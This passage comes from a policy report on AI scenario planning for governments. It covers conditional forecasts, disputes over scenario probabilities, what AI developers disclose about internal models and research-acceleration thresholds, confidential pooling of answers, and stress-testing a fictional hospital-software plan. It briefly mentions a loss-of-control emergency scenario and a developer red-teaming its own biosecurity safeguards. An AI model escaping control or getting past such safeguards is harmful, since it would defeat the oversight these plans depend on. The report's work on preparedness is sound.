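### Forecasts that start with "if"

A conditional forecast is an estimate of what would follow if a stated condition held. Suppose one official thinks there is a 10% chance that by January 2029 anybody will be able to download a system that breaks into old hospital software, and another thinks the chance is 60%. They could start work on a plan without resolving this disagreement if both accept that Northland's hospitals would be exposed for 24 months if this happened.

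Karger and colleagues asked for economic forecasts in this form, alongside each person's overall expectation. These are the median answers for the middle of the century:

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth, overall expectation | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Yearly economic growth if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
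| Adults working or seeking work, overall expectation | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Adults working or seeking work if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

The three expert groups nearly agree on how rapid progress would affect the workforce. They disagree about growth, for which the AI experts' figure is 50% higher than the economists'.

Conditional forecasts also allow a check on consistency. A person's overall expectation should be roughly the average of the conditional forecasts, each multiplied by the probability of its scenario. For growth up to 2030, the median economist expects 2.0% a year with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate and 3.3% with rapid:

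0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47

The economists' own overall figure was 2.5%, so as a group they were consistent. Karger and colleagues ran a looser version of this check on each respondent and invited those with odd answers to review them.

These economists disagreed more about the consequences of AI progress than about its pace. When Karger and colleagues broke down the total variation in the forecasts of growth up to 2030, more than four-fifths came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about what happens within a given scenario made up 16.1%, and disagreement about which scenario will happen made up only 0.3%.

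Some of that 16.1% may reflect disagreement about AI. Each scenario bundles coding with robotics, so two economists who accept "rapid progress" may be imagining different capabilities. The researchers think this effect was small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

In a pilot study, *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), METR and the institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups were told to assume that AI does better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Most of the original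 gap therefore came from disagreement about whether AI would reach that level.

The same groups also gave probabilities for extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a halving of world energy use in one year. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close this gap. The written reasons suggest that the groups differed because experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human level in all areas, while superforecasters were split on that and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. With eighteen participants, the probabilities are not very reliable. But the method showed where the groups disagreed, and a shared scenario set can do the same for two ministries if its scenarios are specific enough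 for both to imagine the same thing.

### The dispute over probabilities

Neither the UK set nor the OECD set includes estimates of how likely its scenarios are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that all four OECD scenarios are plausible by 2030.

Climate researchers have already debated whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published forty scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions and declined to rank them by likelihood. Its next assessment used them to project warming of between 1.4°C and 5.8°C by 2100. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers could not judge the danger without knowing whether 5.8°C was likely or remote. He argued that if experts would not estimate the probabilities, users with less knowledge would guess them.

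Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probability in the natural sciences depends on repeated measurement, which is impossible for the twenty-first century, and that emissions also depend on what people choose to do. In their view, an expert's probability would therefore be an opinion that looked like a measurement, and it would hide the uncertainty.

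Later experience supports Schneider on how users behave. Researchers who used the newer climate framework chose its highest forcing level more often than any other, and many readers took the results as a picture of where the world was heading. Budgets also imply weights. A ministry that spends nothing on an early-arrival scenario has given it a low weight, even if nobody wrote one down. Treating all scenarios as equally likely also assigns weights, and these depend arbitrarily on the number of scenarios in the set. The most extreme scenario would get 20% in the UK set of five and 25% in the OECD set of four.

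But publishing probabilities also causes problems. People wrongly cited LEAP's 23% figure as the chance of rapid progress. Readers may also dismiss a scenario because its probability is low, and an average across scenarios will not show what they are overlooking. If the economists doubled the probability they gave rapid progress from 14% to 28%, and cut the other two in proportion, their expected growth up to 2030 would rise only from about 2.5% to 2.6%. A finance ministry that planned for the average would hardly notice the change, even though the economists were least certain about growth in the rapid scenario. Their typical range for yearly growth in that scenario in the late 2040s was 1% to 7%.

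For AI sets, the point about human choice is the most serious. The UK scenarios leave out new British policy, so a probability for one of them would apply to a world that nobody expects. Probabilities also have to add up to 100%, but five detailed scenarios scored on six axes cover only a tiny part of what could happen. The scenario writers would have to ask which scenario will be closest to the actual outcome, as the institute does, and explain how to judge closeness.

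Probabilities also go out of date faster than scenarios do. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP members to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that before the survey closed on 11 May, METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes. Conditional forecasts may last longer. LEAP members surveyed in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability than the participants in the economic study had, but their economic forecasts were similar.

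### Letting each user state its own weights

Schneider was right that decisions need probabilities, but that doesn't mean the team writing a shared set should supply them. The team can publish the scenarios without probabilities and ask each user to state its own next to its results. Readers can then see whether two ministries differ in their plans or in their expectations.

Northland's hospital software shows how this works. Suppose the health ministry considers two scenarios. With fast progress, the free system arrives in January 2029. With slow progress, it arrives in January 2031. The ministry estimates that each month of exposure costs $10 million, and it has three possible plans:

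| Plan | Extra spending | Months exposed if progress is fast | Total cost if fast | Total cost if slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the schedule (finish December 2030) | $0 | 24 | $240 million | $0 |
| Speed up (finish December 2029) | $20 million | 12 | $140 million | $20 million |
| Rush (finish December 2028) | $80 million | 0 | $80 million | $80 million |

If the ministry assigns probability p to fast progress, the expected cost in millions is 240p for keeping the schedule, 20 + 120p for speeding up, and 80 for rushing.

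| Weight on fast progress | Keep the schedule | Speed up | Rush | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $24 million | $32 million | $80 million | Keep the schedule |
| 30% | $72 million | $56 million | $80 million | Speed up |
| 60% | $144 million | $92 million | $80 million | Rush |

The first switch comes where 240p = 20 + 120p, which gives p = 1/6, or about 17%. The second comes where 20 + 120p = 80, which gives p = 1/2. Two officials who put the chance of fast progress at 20% and 45% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should speed up. Officials at 10% and 20% do need to discuss theirs, because their estimates fall on either side of the 17% threshold. If a ministry with these costs keeps its schedule, it is acting as if fast progress were less than 17% likely, and parliament can ask whether the ministry believes that.

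The ministry cannot simply use the economists' 14%, which is for a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most things. A free system that breaks into old software could easily arrive with only moderate progress.

A ministry that refuses to state any weights can still choose by comparing the regret of each plan, meaning how much more the plan costs than the best plan for the scenario that actually happens. At worst, keeping the schedule costs $160 million more than rushing would have, speeding up costs $60 million more than the best plan, and rushing costs $80 million more. Choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case regret therefore favours speeding up. This rule prevents the ministry from neglecting unlikely scenarios, but it ignores how unlikely they are, so adding a single far-fetched scenario could change the choice.

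The answer depends even more on the estimate of $10 million a month in harm, since such estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten. At $100 million a month, the best choice changes at weights of about 2% and 5%, so almost anyone would rush. At $1 million a month, the ministry should keep its schedule even if it is certain that progress will be fast. A ministry that publishes its weight should therefore also publish its estimate of harm.

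## What AI developers keep private and how a shared set can use it

Northland's health ministry should speed up its software replacement once it thinks fast progress is more than about 17% likely. Staff at a leading developer could probably help it decide, because they know what their unreleased models can do and when the next ones will finish training. Most of this knowledge stays inside the company, and outsiders can't work it out from test results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks don't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from the developers.

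### Six assumptions that developers could supply

The authors of a shared set have to assume six things about each developer. By the end of November 2026, this much was public:

| Assumption | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Training dates and compute | When three Anthropic training runs ended, published afterwards | Dates and size of coming runs |
| Expected capability | OpenAI's target date for an AI researcher; Anthropic's expectation that coming models will meet its research threshold | What each company expects its next model to be able to do |
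| Lead of internal models over released ones | METR's study of Anthropic up to October | The lead since then |
| Share of research done by AI | Several figures from Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic's evidence on what could slow further acceleration |
| Security plans | Goals, some with dates | Detailed measures |
| Response at each threshold | Planned safeguards | Whether the company would stop |

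Planners usually learn training dates too late to use them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Anthropic had told the public about one of them in August, but METR's list of when all three finished came out only in November. A safety institute that needs testers in July has to know the dates by spring. Belfield (2025) proposes in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that before a large training run, developers disclose its expected dates and compute, the model's expected ability, and how many weeks outside evaluators will get. He expects this to take little extra work because the companies already have the information.

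Belfield also suggests checking the answers against each other, since a given amount of compute and data should produce a roughly predictable level of ability. That check now looks weaker, because METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Anyone who had estimated the company's progress from its data centres would have guessed too low, so planners need to ask about expected ability directly.

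OpenAI has said it aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI do what people intend) by March 2028. A fast scenario could use this date, but its writers would still have to decide what task length and success rate the date implies.

Anthropic's figures on AI's share of its research depend heavily on the measure used. Claude writes 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic estimated, using its own models as raters, that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August 2026. Employees who use the most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's benchmark scores grew only 1.9 times as fast as before. If a scenario writer starts with a time horizon that doubles every seven months, dividing that doubling time by 12 gives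 18 days, while dividing it by 1.9 gives just under four months.

The lead of internal models over public ones may soon matter more. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. If the company keeps training models during the pause, a capability path based on the best public model will fall further behind the best model anywhere.

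### What Anthropic's reports and roadmaps add

Anthropic publishes more about its plans than a planner might expect. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months, covering released models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days from recognising the increased risk to publish an analysis. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly covers the unreleased "Model 2" as well as Mythos 5.

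The policy also requires a roadmap of safety goals. One goal was to find ways around Anthropic's own safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027 and stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October 2026. This format suits a shared set because it gives a measurable result, a date and a level of confidence, and readers can check the outcome. However, Anthropic calls the goals public targets, not hard commitments, so a ministry should not build a plan that fails if Anthropic misses one.

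It is harder to determine what the company would do at a threshold. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security projects and publish risk reports that outsiders review. Whether it would also stop development depends partly on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a model that can do this, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold.

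One developer's plan depends on facts that other developers keep secret, and a shared scenario can stipulate those facts. Suppose no competitor is within a year of Anthropic in one scenario, while in a variant a competitor is two months behind. Anthropic could say what it would do in each without revealing which it believes is true. A cyber agency would then know whether to count on a delay in each scenario.

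### Why "threshold reached" means different things

Developers define their thresholds too differently for ministries to use them as triggers. The table compares thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, taken from Anthropic's policy of July 2026, the "Critical" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and the Frontier Safety Framework that Google DeepMind published in September 2025.

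| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Twice the earlier rate | Five times the earlier rate, for several months | "Substantially" faster, with no number |
| Earlier rate | Without significant help from AI | In 2024 | Historical rates |
| Counts progress it only expects | Yes | No | No |
| Other way to qualify | AI could replace all its researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost | An AI agent is better than human research scientists | AI could replace any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost (a separate level) |

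The difference between two and five is large because the gains compound. Anthropic gives an example in which more compute and better methods together normally increase effective compute ninefold each year. At twice that rate of progress, the yearly increase would be 81-fold (9²), and at five times the rate it would be about 59,000-fold (9⁵). METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic corresponds to about 65-fold, which is close to Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's.

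OpenAI also has a lower level, "High", at which AI helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. If Anthropic's employees are even roughly right about their productivity, Anthropic has probably passed this level. It could therefore be above one of OpenAI's levels, below the other, and almost exactly at the level it set for itself.

Even a single company can give two answers about whether it has met its own threshold. The report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, states that Anthropic does not think the model has met the threshold, although the assessment is uncertain. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors the next day that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But a ministry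 whose trigger was "Anthropic reaches its research threshold" would have acted on the statement to investors and not on the report.

Outsiders might have dated the event earlier. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That date was almost four months before the statement to investors, or about one doubling of the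 time horizon at the recent pace.

The wording of thresholds also changes. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Anthropic (2026) says it made one revision because readers could have taken "doubling the rate of progress" to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier to achieve. Such changes can be improvements. The Federation of American Scientists objected in *Scaling AI Safely* that reasonable people would disagree about phrases such as "substantial increase" in the 2023 policies, and a factor of two is much clearer. But a planner who records "threshold not reached" in March and "threshold reached" in November needs to check that the threshold stayed the same.

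A shared set should therefore define its own levels and include questions for every developer to answer in those terms. One question could be whether a developer's best internal model completes software tasks of 167 working hours at a 50% success rate, measured as in the minimal specification. Developers could keep their own thresholds for their own decisions.

### How good the reasons for secrecy are

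Anthropic told METR that it redacted evidence to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions more fully in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

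This is a good reason to hide the causes of the acceleration, but a much weaker reason to hide its speed. Scenario authors need to know the speed, and Anthropic did let METR publish it. Planners also want to know whether the acceleration will continue, and for that they would need the evidence on bottlenecks. But an explanation of why nothing is slowing a company down may well reveal the method behind the acceleration.

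Competition is a stronger reason for keeping dates private. Belfield notes that rivals could use training dates and compute to estimate a company's costs and release plans, and bring forward their own launches. Publishing a range of dates would remove much of this advantage. If the invented developer said "the first half of 2028" instead of "January 2028", the ministry's hospital plan would hardly change, but a rival could no longer time its own launch for a week earlier. Keeping the locations of the largest data centres secret achieves less, because satellite images show them and their power supplies.

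Developers have good reason to withhold details of their security, because thieves can use a list of defences to work out what is missing. Planners don't need that list. Belfield suggests that companies publicly state whether their security is sufficient and give the details only to trusted bodies such as their home governments.

Developers can also cite antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may tell each other about their plans. But Belfield thinks the law should not stop them from publishing this information or giving it to a government. The concern arises when a few competitors exchange the information privately, and they can reduce the concern by going through a third party or a government process. Antitrust law therefore affects who should collect the answers more than whether developers can give them.

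Liability is harder to dismiss, because a company that writes down how its model might cause harm creates a document that a future plaintiff could use. Belfield mentions the related allegation that openness about training data would reveal copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits. Scenarios reduce the risk a little, since a developer can say what it would do if criminals obtained its model without saying that it expects them to. But if the developer says it would do nothing, a plaintiff might still use that answer in court.

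Securities rules can both discourage and prompt disclosure. American law gives companies some protection when their forecasts turn out wrong, but not for forecasts made in an initial public offering. A company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic is, therefore has reason to say little about 2028. But the same offering led Anthropic to tell investors that it had met its research threshold, so planners may sometimes learn more from a prospectus than from a safety report.

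Some developers may fear that a frank forecast will lead to regulation. Belfield argues that surprising the government is more dangerous for them, because a government that learns of a powerful model from a company's blog post may overreact. There is little evidence for either view. The fear of regulation seems less justified in Washington, where the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, than in Brussels or Sacramento.

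### What the law requires

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training, where appropriate. They also agreed to give trusted bodies, including their home governments, the details they could not publish. These promises are voluntary. The law goes further in some respects but mostly covers models that already exist.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the main exception. Companies choose whether to sign it, although the EU's AI Act applies to them either way. Signatories define tiers for each serious risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on forecasts produced jointly with other companies. They must also write scenarios for each serious risk they identify.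 The European Commission's AI Office receives the full document, while the public may see only a summary.

The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. The Commission learns from this notice that a large model is coming, but not what the model will be able to do.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require equivalent forecasts. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds, and publish a report with each new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They can redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far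 as they can without revealing the secrets, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and that these served as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules. That origin helps explain why each company still defines its own levels. The AI Office may hold ten forecasts of when a company will reach its next level, but if the levels differ, it can't put the dates on one chart. Fixing this would take fairly little extra work, because a signatory that is already estimating one date could estimate another for a level defined in the shared set.

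### Using private answers without publishing them

Planners have four main ways to use what developers will not publish:

| Method | Who sees the exact answer | What planners get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges | Only the developer | A span of dates or values | Nobody can check it |
| Confidential filing | A government body | Scenario values that the body has adjusted | Other users have to take the values on trust |
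| Pooling | A trusted third party | A total, average or range for several developers | Few developers, so rivals can guess |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators inside the company | Findings that outsiders have checked | The company may control what they publish |

Ranges are the easiest to start with because each developer can act alone. A developer might choose a range too wide to be useful, so the set's writers should fix the width in advance, for example at six months.

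If developers filed information confidentially, a government body could adjust the set without explaining exactly why. For example, it could raise the starting value of a capability path if it learned that several internal models were well ahead of the public ones. Users in other countries might reasonably distrust a number that nobody will explain, and the government might classify the whole filing.

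Embedded evaluators can examine the evidence behind an answer. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents. A ministry that received only the company's conclusion would not have known this. For its later study, METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on the redactions.

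That arrangement would work better for a shared set if the parties agreed on the questions before the evaluators started. The evaluators could then publish a yes or no answer to "Is the best internal model more than six months ahead of the best released one?" while the company kept the evidence private. In the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) already recommend something similar, with developers leaving dangerous details out of their public reports, showing them to an independent body, and printing a statement from that body. They also ask for predictions of near-term performance, which scenario authors could use directly.

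Pooling developers' plans requires someone they all trust. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is an obvious candidate. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, so they already have channels for sensitive material, though pooling their plans would be a further step. Because the members fund the Forum, a ministry might have more confidence in figures from a national statistics office or a safety institute.

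### A pool of five developers

Suppose five invented developers tell a trusted third party how many months their best internal model is ahead of their best released one. Their answers are 3 months for A, 4 for B, 5 for C, 6 for D and 12 for E. The third party publishes only the average, which is 30/5 = 6 months. How much this gives away depends on who takes part:

| Who takes part | Published average | What others can work out |
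|---|---|---|
| All five | 6 months | E subtracts its own 12 and learns that the others average 4.5 |
| A, B, C and D, after E drops out of the next round | 4.5 months | If no answer has changed, everybody learns that E's was 5 × 6 − 4 × 4.5 = 12 |
| A, D and E | 7 months | If A's lead is already public, D learns that E's is 21 − 3 − 6 = 12 |
| A and E | 7.5 months | Each learns the other's exact answer |

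American antitrust authorities once had a rule of thumb for such surveys in health care. A third party had to collect the data, the data had to be more than three months old, and each figure had to draw on at least five providers, with none accounting for more than 25% of it. The authorities withdrew this guidance in 2023, but it is still a useful check. E accounts for 12 of the 30 months, or 40%, so this pool would exceed the 25% limit even with five members. Plans for future training runs would fail the age test, which is a reason to get legal advice before pooling them.

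Adding more members would help hide E. If seven smaller developers joined, each with a lead of one month, E would be one of twelve, but the average would fall to 37/12, or about 3 months, and would mostly describe companies that matter less to the cyber agency. Adding random noise would also make the average less useful. If answers can range from 0 to 12 months, one developer can move an average of five by up to 2.4 months, so hiding its answer takes about that much noise. With a hundred developers, about 0.12 months would be enough, but nobody expects there to be that many leading developers.

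The average also leaves out what planners most need to know, so an agency that prepared for it would be unprepared for E. If time horizons double every four months, an internal model with a 6-month lead has a time horizon 2.8 times that of the best released model, and one with a 12-month lead has a time horizon 8 times as long. If the public models can complete 12-hour tasks, the internal model could complete 34-hour tasks with the shorter lead and 96-hour tasks with the longer one.

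A shared set makes it possible to ask a question that reveals less. Its writers could publish one scenario with a lead of 3 months and another with a lead of 9, then ask the third party only whether any developer is outside that range. Here the answer is yes, so they would raise the upper value to 12 or 15 months. Rivals would learn that some developer is more than 9 months ahead and might guess that it is E, but they would not learn the exact figure or how E got ahead. Planners would get a scenario that covers E's model without anybody naming the company.

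The third party still has to rely on what E reports. E might understate its lead to avoid attention or exaggerate it to impress the other members, and the third party cannot detect either from the pooled answers. An evaluator inside the company could check the figure before E submits it, which is a good reason to combine the two methods.

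## Testing plans against the set and comparing the results

A scenario that covers developer E's 12-month lead helps the cyber agency only if its officials test their plan against it. They also have to record the result in a form other organisations can use.

### From a plan to a published result

The planners first state the plan's goal and its assumptions. The goal has to be specific enough that they can tell whether the plan has missed it. "Make hospitals more resilient" passes the test in every scenario because nobody can say when it has failed. A more testable goal is "No hospital runs the old software once anybody can download a system that breaks into it", which can fail on a particular date.

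They then run the plan through every scenario in the set. If a scenario gives a value for something, they use it in place of their own assumption. If it doesn't, they keep their assumption and say so. Northland's health ministry would replace its January 2031 arrival date with the scenario's January 2029, but would go on assuming that its contractor finishes on time. For each scenario, the planners record where and when the plan first fails, work out a remedy, and report the result in the same format as everybody else:

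| Entry | Northland's report on one scenario |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Early arrival: free system in January 2029 (version 1, no amendments) |
| Goal | No hospital runs the old software once the free system is out |
| Own assumptions | The contractor finishes on time, in December 2030 |
| Result | Fails from January 2029, for 24 months |
| Cause | The free system arrives before the work ends |
| Remedy | Finish by December 2028, for an extra $80 million |
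| Who must act, and by when | The finance ministry, by December 2026 |

Planners should include the last entry because it is the most urgent. The work takes two years, so the contractor has to start in January 2027 to finish by December 2028. Anyone who reads the report in March 2027 will know that this remedy is no longer available. The ministry should also fill in the form for scenarios that its plan survives, since readers who see only the failures can't tell how many tests the plan passed.

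Noticing a threat can be a separate problem from responding to it. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) work through three emergency scenarios for the US government, starting each with how it would detect the threat. In the loss of control scenario, some of the developer's employees are worried about a new model but don't know whom in government to tell. A plan that starts when the government learns of the danger would fail in this scenario before its first step. The paper recommends regular interviews with developers' staff and a hotline run by people who would understand what callers report.

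### The UK guide's three exercises

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises to departments that use its 2026 set. One is a stress test, in which officials ask what would help or hinder a policy in each of the five scenarios, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or change today. They might give priority to actions that are useful in more than one scenario.

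In backcasting, officials choose the future they want in 2030 and work back to the present to find the steps that lead there. They separate the steps that Britain controls from those it can only influence. If Northland wanted its hospitals to have no old software by January 2029, it would work out that a contractor had to start in January 2027, which would require a budget decision in December 2026. Backcasting produces a plan but doesn't test it, so officials should then test the plan against all the scenarios, as they would any other plan.

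The remaining exercise adds a shock, and the guide distinguishes three types:

| Type of shock | The guide's example |
|---|---|
| A policy that should work fails | Agreed safety checks on AI systems fail because nobody can evaluate general intelligence across all its uses |
| A trend that should continue stops | The big technology companies fall behind and do not catch up |
| Something unexpected happens | Every country supports the same safety standards |

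The last example is a welcome surprise, but a department that had spent heavily on coping with incompatible national standards would still have wasted some of its money.

If each department invents its own shocks, nobody can compare the results. A scenario set could avoid this by including a few numbered shocks, published in the same way as the short amendments for controlled variation. The Government Office for Science doesn't provide a reporting form either. It describes the output of a stress test as "a more resilient strategy with clearer assumptions and adaptation points". All thirteen departments and agencies from the workshops could produce such a strategy, and a reader still couldn't tell whose plan fails first.

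The UK scenarios also give few dates between 2026 and 2030, so planners can use them to see that a plan fails, but often not when it fails. To estimate the timing, planners need a capability path with numbers.

### Whether a measure is ready in time

Suppose a plan triggers a measure when the 50% time horizon reaches 40 working hours, or about a week's work. The measure takes 12 months to put in place and must be ready when the horizon reaches 167 hours, a working month. That is growth by a factor of 167/40 = 4.175, or 2.06 doublings, so at a constant pace the planners have 2.06 times the doubling time.

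| Doubling time | Time available | The 12-month measure is | Trigger that would leave 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months early | 51 hours |
| 4 months | 8.2 months | 3.8 months late | 21 hours |
| 89 days | 6.0 months | 6.0 months late | 10 hours |

(The 89 days are METR's estimate, from January 2026, of the pace since 2024.)

The measure is ready in time only at the slowest pace. If planners can't prepare it faster, they can lower the trigger. A trigger of 21 hours would be early enough at a doubling time of four months. At a doubling time of 89 days, the trigger would have to be 10 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed that level in February 2026, so planners who take the fastest scenario seriously should have started by now. If progress turns out to be slow, the drawback of starting early is that the measure is ready before it is needed. With a 21-hour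 trigger and a seven-month doubling time, it would be ready nine months too soon.

Even the success at seven months is fragile, because evaluators need time to test whether a new model has reached the trigger, and ministers need time to meet. If three months pass between the arrival of a 40-hour model and the decision to act, only 11.4 months are left and the measure is late at every pace.

### Three organisations and one delay

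Those 12 months may consist of work by several organisations. Suppose that when AI reaches the 40-hour trigger, three of them act:

- A developer restricts its best hacking model to vetted customers, which takes 4 months.
- The cyber agency lists the hospital systems most at risk, which takes 5 months.
- The health ministry cuts those systems off from the internet, which takes 7 months. It can't start until it has the agency's list.

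| | Ready after | 7-month doubling (14.4 months available) | 4-month doubling (8.2 months) | 89-day doubling (6.0 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 4 months | 10.4 early | 4.2 early | 2.0 early |
| Cyber agency | 5 months | 9.4 early | 3.2 early | 1.0 early |
| Health ministry, if it already had the list | 7 months | 7.4 early | 1.2 early | **1.0 late** |
| Health ministry, waiting for the list | 12 months | 2.4 early | **3.8 late** | **6.0 late** |

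If each organisation tested only its own work, the three would report only one failure, the ministry's at the fastest pace. Including the wait for the list adds a second failure, at a doubling time of four months, and makes the first five months worse.

The best remedy is for the cyber agency to draw up the list now instead of waiting for the trigger. The ministry would then need only 7 months and would be ready in time at the four-month pace. But the agency passed its own test in all three scenarios, so it has no reason of its own to start early. The developer could help by lending the agency its model to search for weak systems, but if that cut the agency's work from 5 months to 2, the ministry would still finish after 9 months, slightly too late. Neither remedy is enough at the 89-day pace, where the ministry would have to save a month of its own even if the list were ready.

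The reporting form needs an entry for the plan's own assumptions. If the ministry writes "we will have the agency's list on the first day" and the agency writes "we start the list when AI reaches the trigger", anybody who reads both forms can see that the list may not be ready when the ministry expects it.

### Regret and robustness

When no plan is best in every scenario, planners need a rule for choosing. One rule, already applied to Northland's schedule, is to pick the plan with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse a plan does in a scenario than the best plan for that scenario. Another is to pick the most robust plan, which is the one that meets a standard the planners set beforehand in as many scenarios as possible.

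The two rules can disagree. Suppose Northland has 100 hospitals with old software, and enough emergency specialists to help 20 of them at once. It can replace the software or isolate the old systems from the internet. Replacement achieves little at first, because the contractors spend months preparing, but then most hospitals switch over at about the same time. Isolation protects many hospitals quickly, but it is difficult in others and impossible in ten. The table shows how many hospitals are still exposed when AI reaches the dangerous level:

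| | 14.4 months available | 8.2 months | 6.0 months | Scenarios with 20 or fewer exposed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0 | 18 | 70 | 2 of 3 | 30 |
| Isolation | 10 | 35 | 40 | 1 of 3 | 17 |

Replacement is more robust because it meets the standard in two scenarios and isolation in only one. But in the fastest scenario, replacement leaves 70 hospitals exposed, 30 more than isolation would. Isolation leaves at most 17 more hospitals exposed than replacement, in the middle scenario, so a ministry that wants to limit its regret would choose isolation.

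Which rule suits Northland depends on how the harm grows. If the specialists can cope with 20 hospitals and patients start dying at the 21st, the standard of 20 marks a real threshold, and the ministry should count the scenarios in which each plan meets it. If each additional hospital adds about the same amount of harm, 20 is not a threshold, and regret is the better guide.

Both rules have weaknesses that a ministry could exploit to get the answer it wants. Robustness depends on the standard. If Northland trained enough specialists for 40 hospitals, isolation would pass all three scenarios and replacement still only two. Robustness also depends on which scenarios are in the set. The UK set has two scenarios with slow AI progress, so a plan that needs slow progress could pass twice, partly for the same reason.

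A plan's regret depends on which other plans are on the list. Suppose a contractor offers to switch every hospital over on one day in the eighth month. This plan would leave no hospitals exposed in the first two scenarios and all 100 in the fastest, where its regret would be 60. The ministry would reject it under the regret rule, but its good result in the middle scenario would raise isolation's regret there from 17 to 35. Replacement's largest regret would stay at 30, so the ministry would now prefer replacement to isolation.

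A ministry should publish the number of exposed hospitals in every scenario, along with any score it calculates. Readers can then apply whichever rule they prefer, or add a plan that the ministry left out.

### What the health department gained and lost

Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the shared set to its own field. It assumed high AI capability and kept three of the five scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. According to the Government Office for Science, the department reasoned that advanced AI will exist in any case, and that the strategic question is how the health system deploys it, governs it and captures its value.

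It gave the other parameters new meanings:

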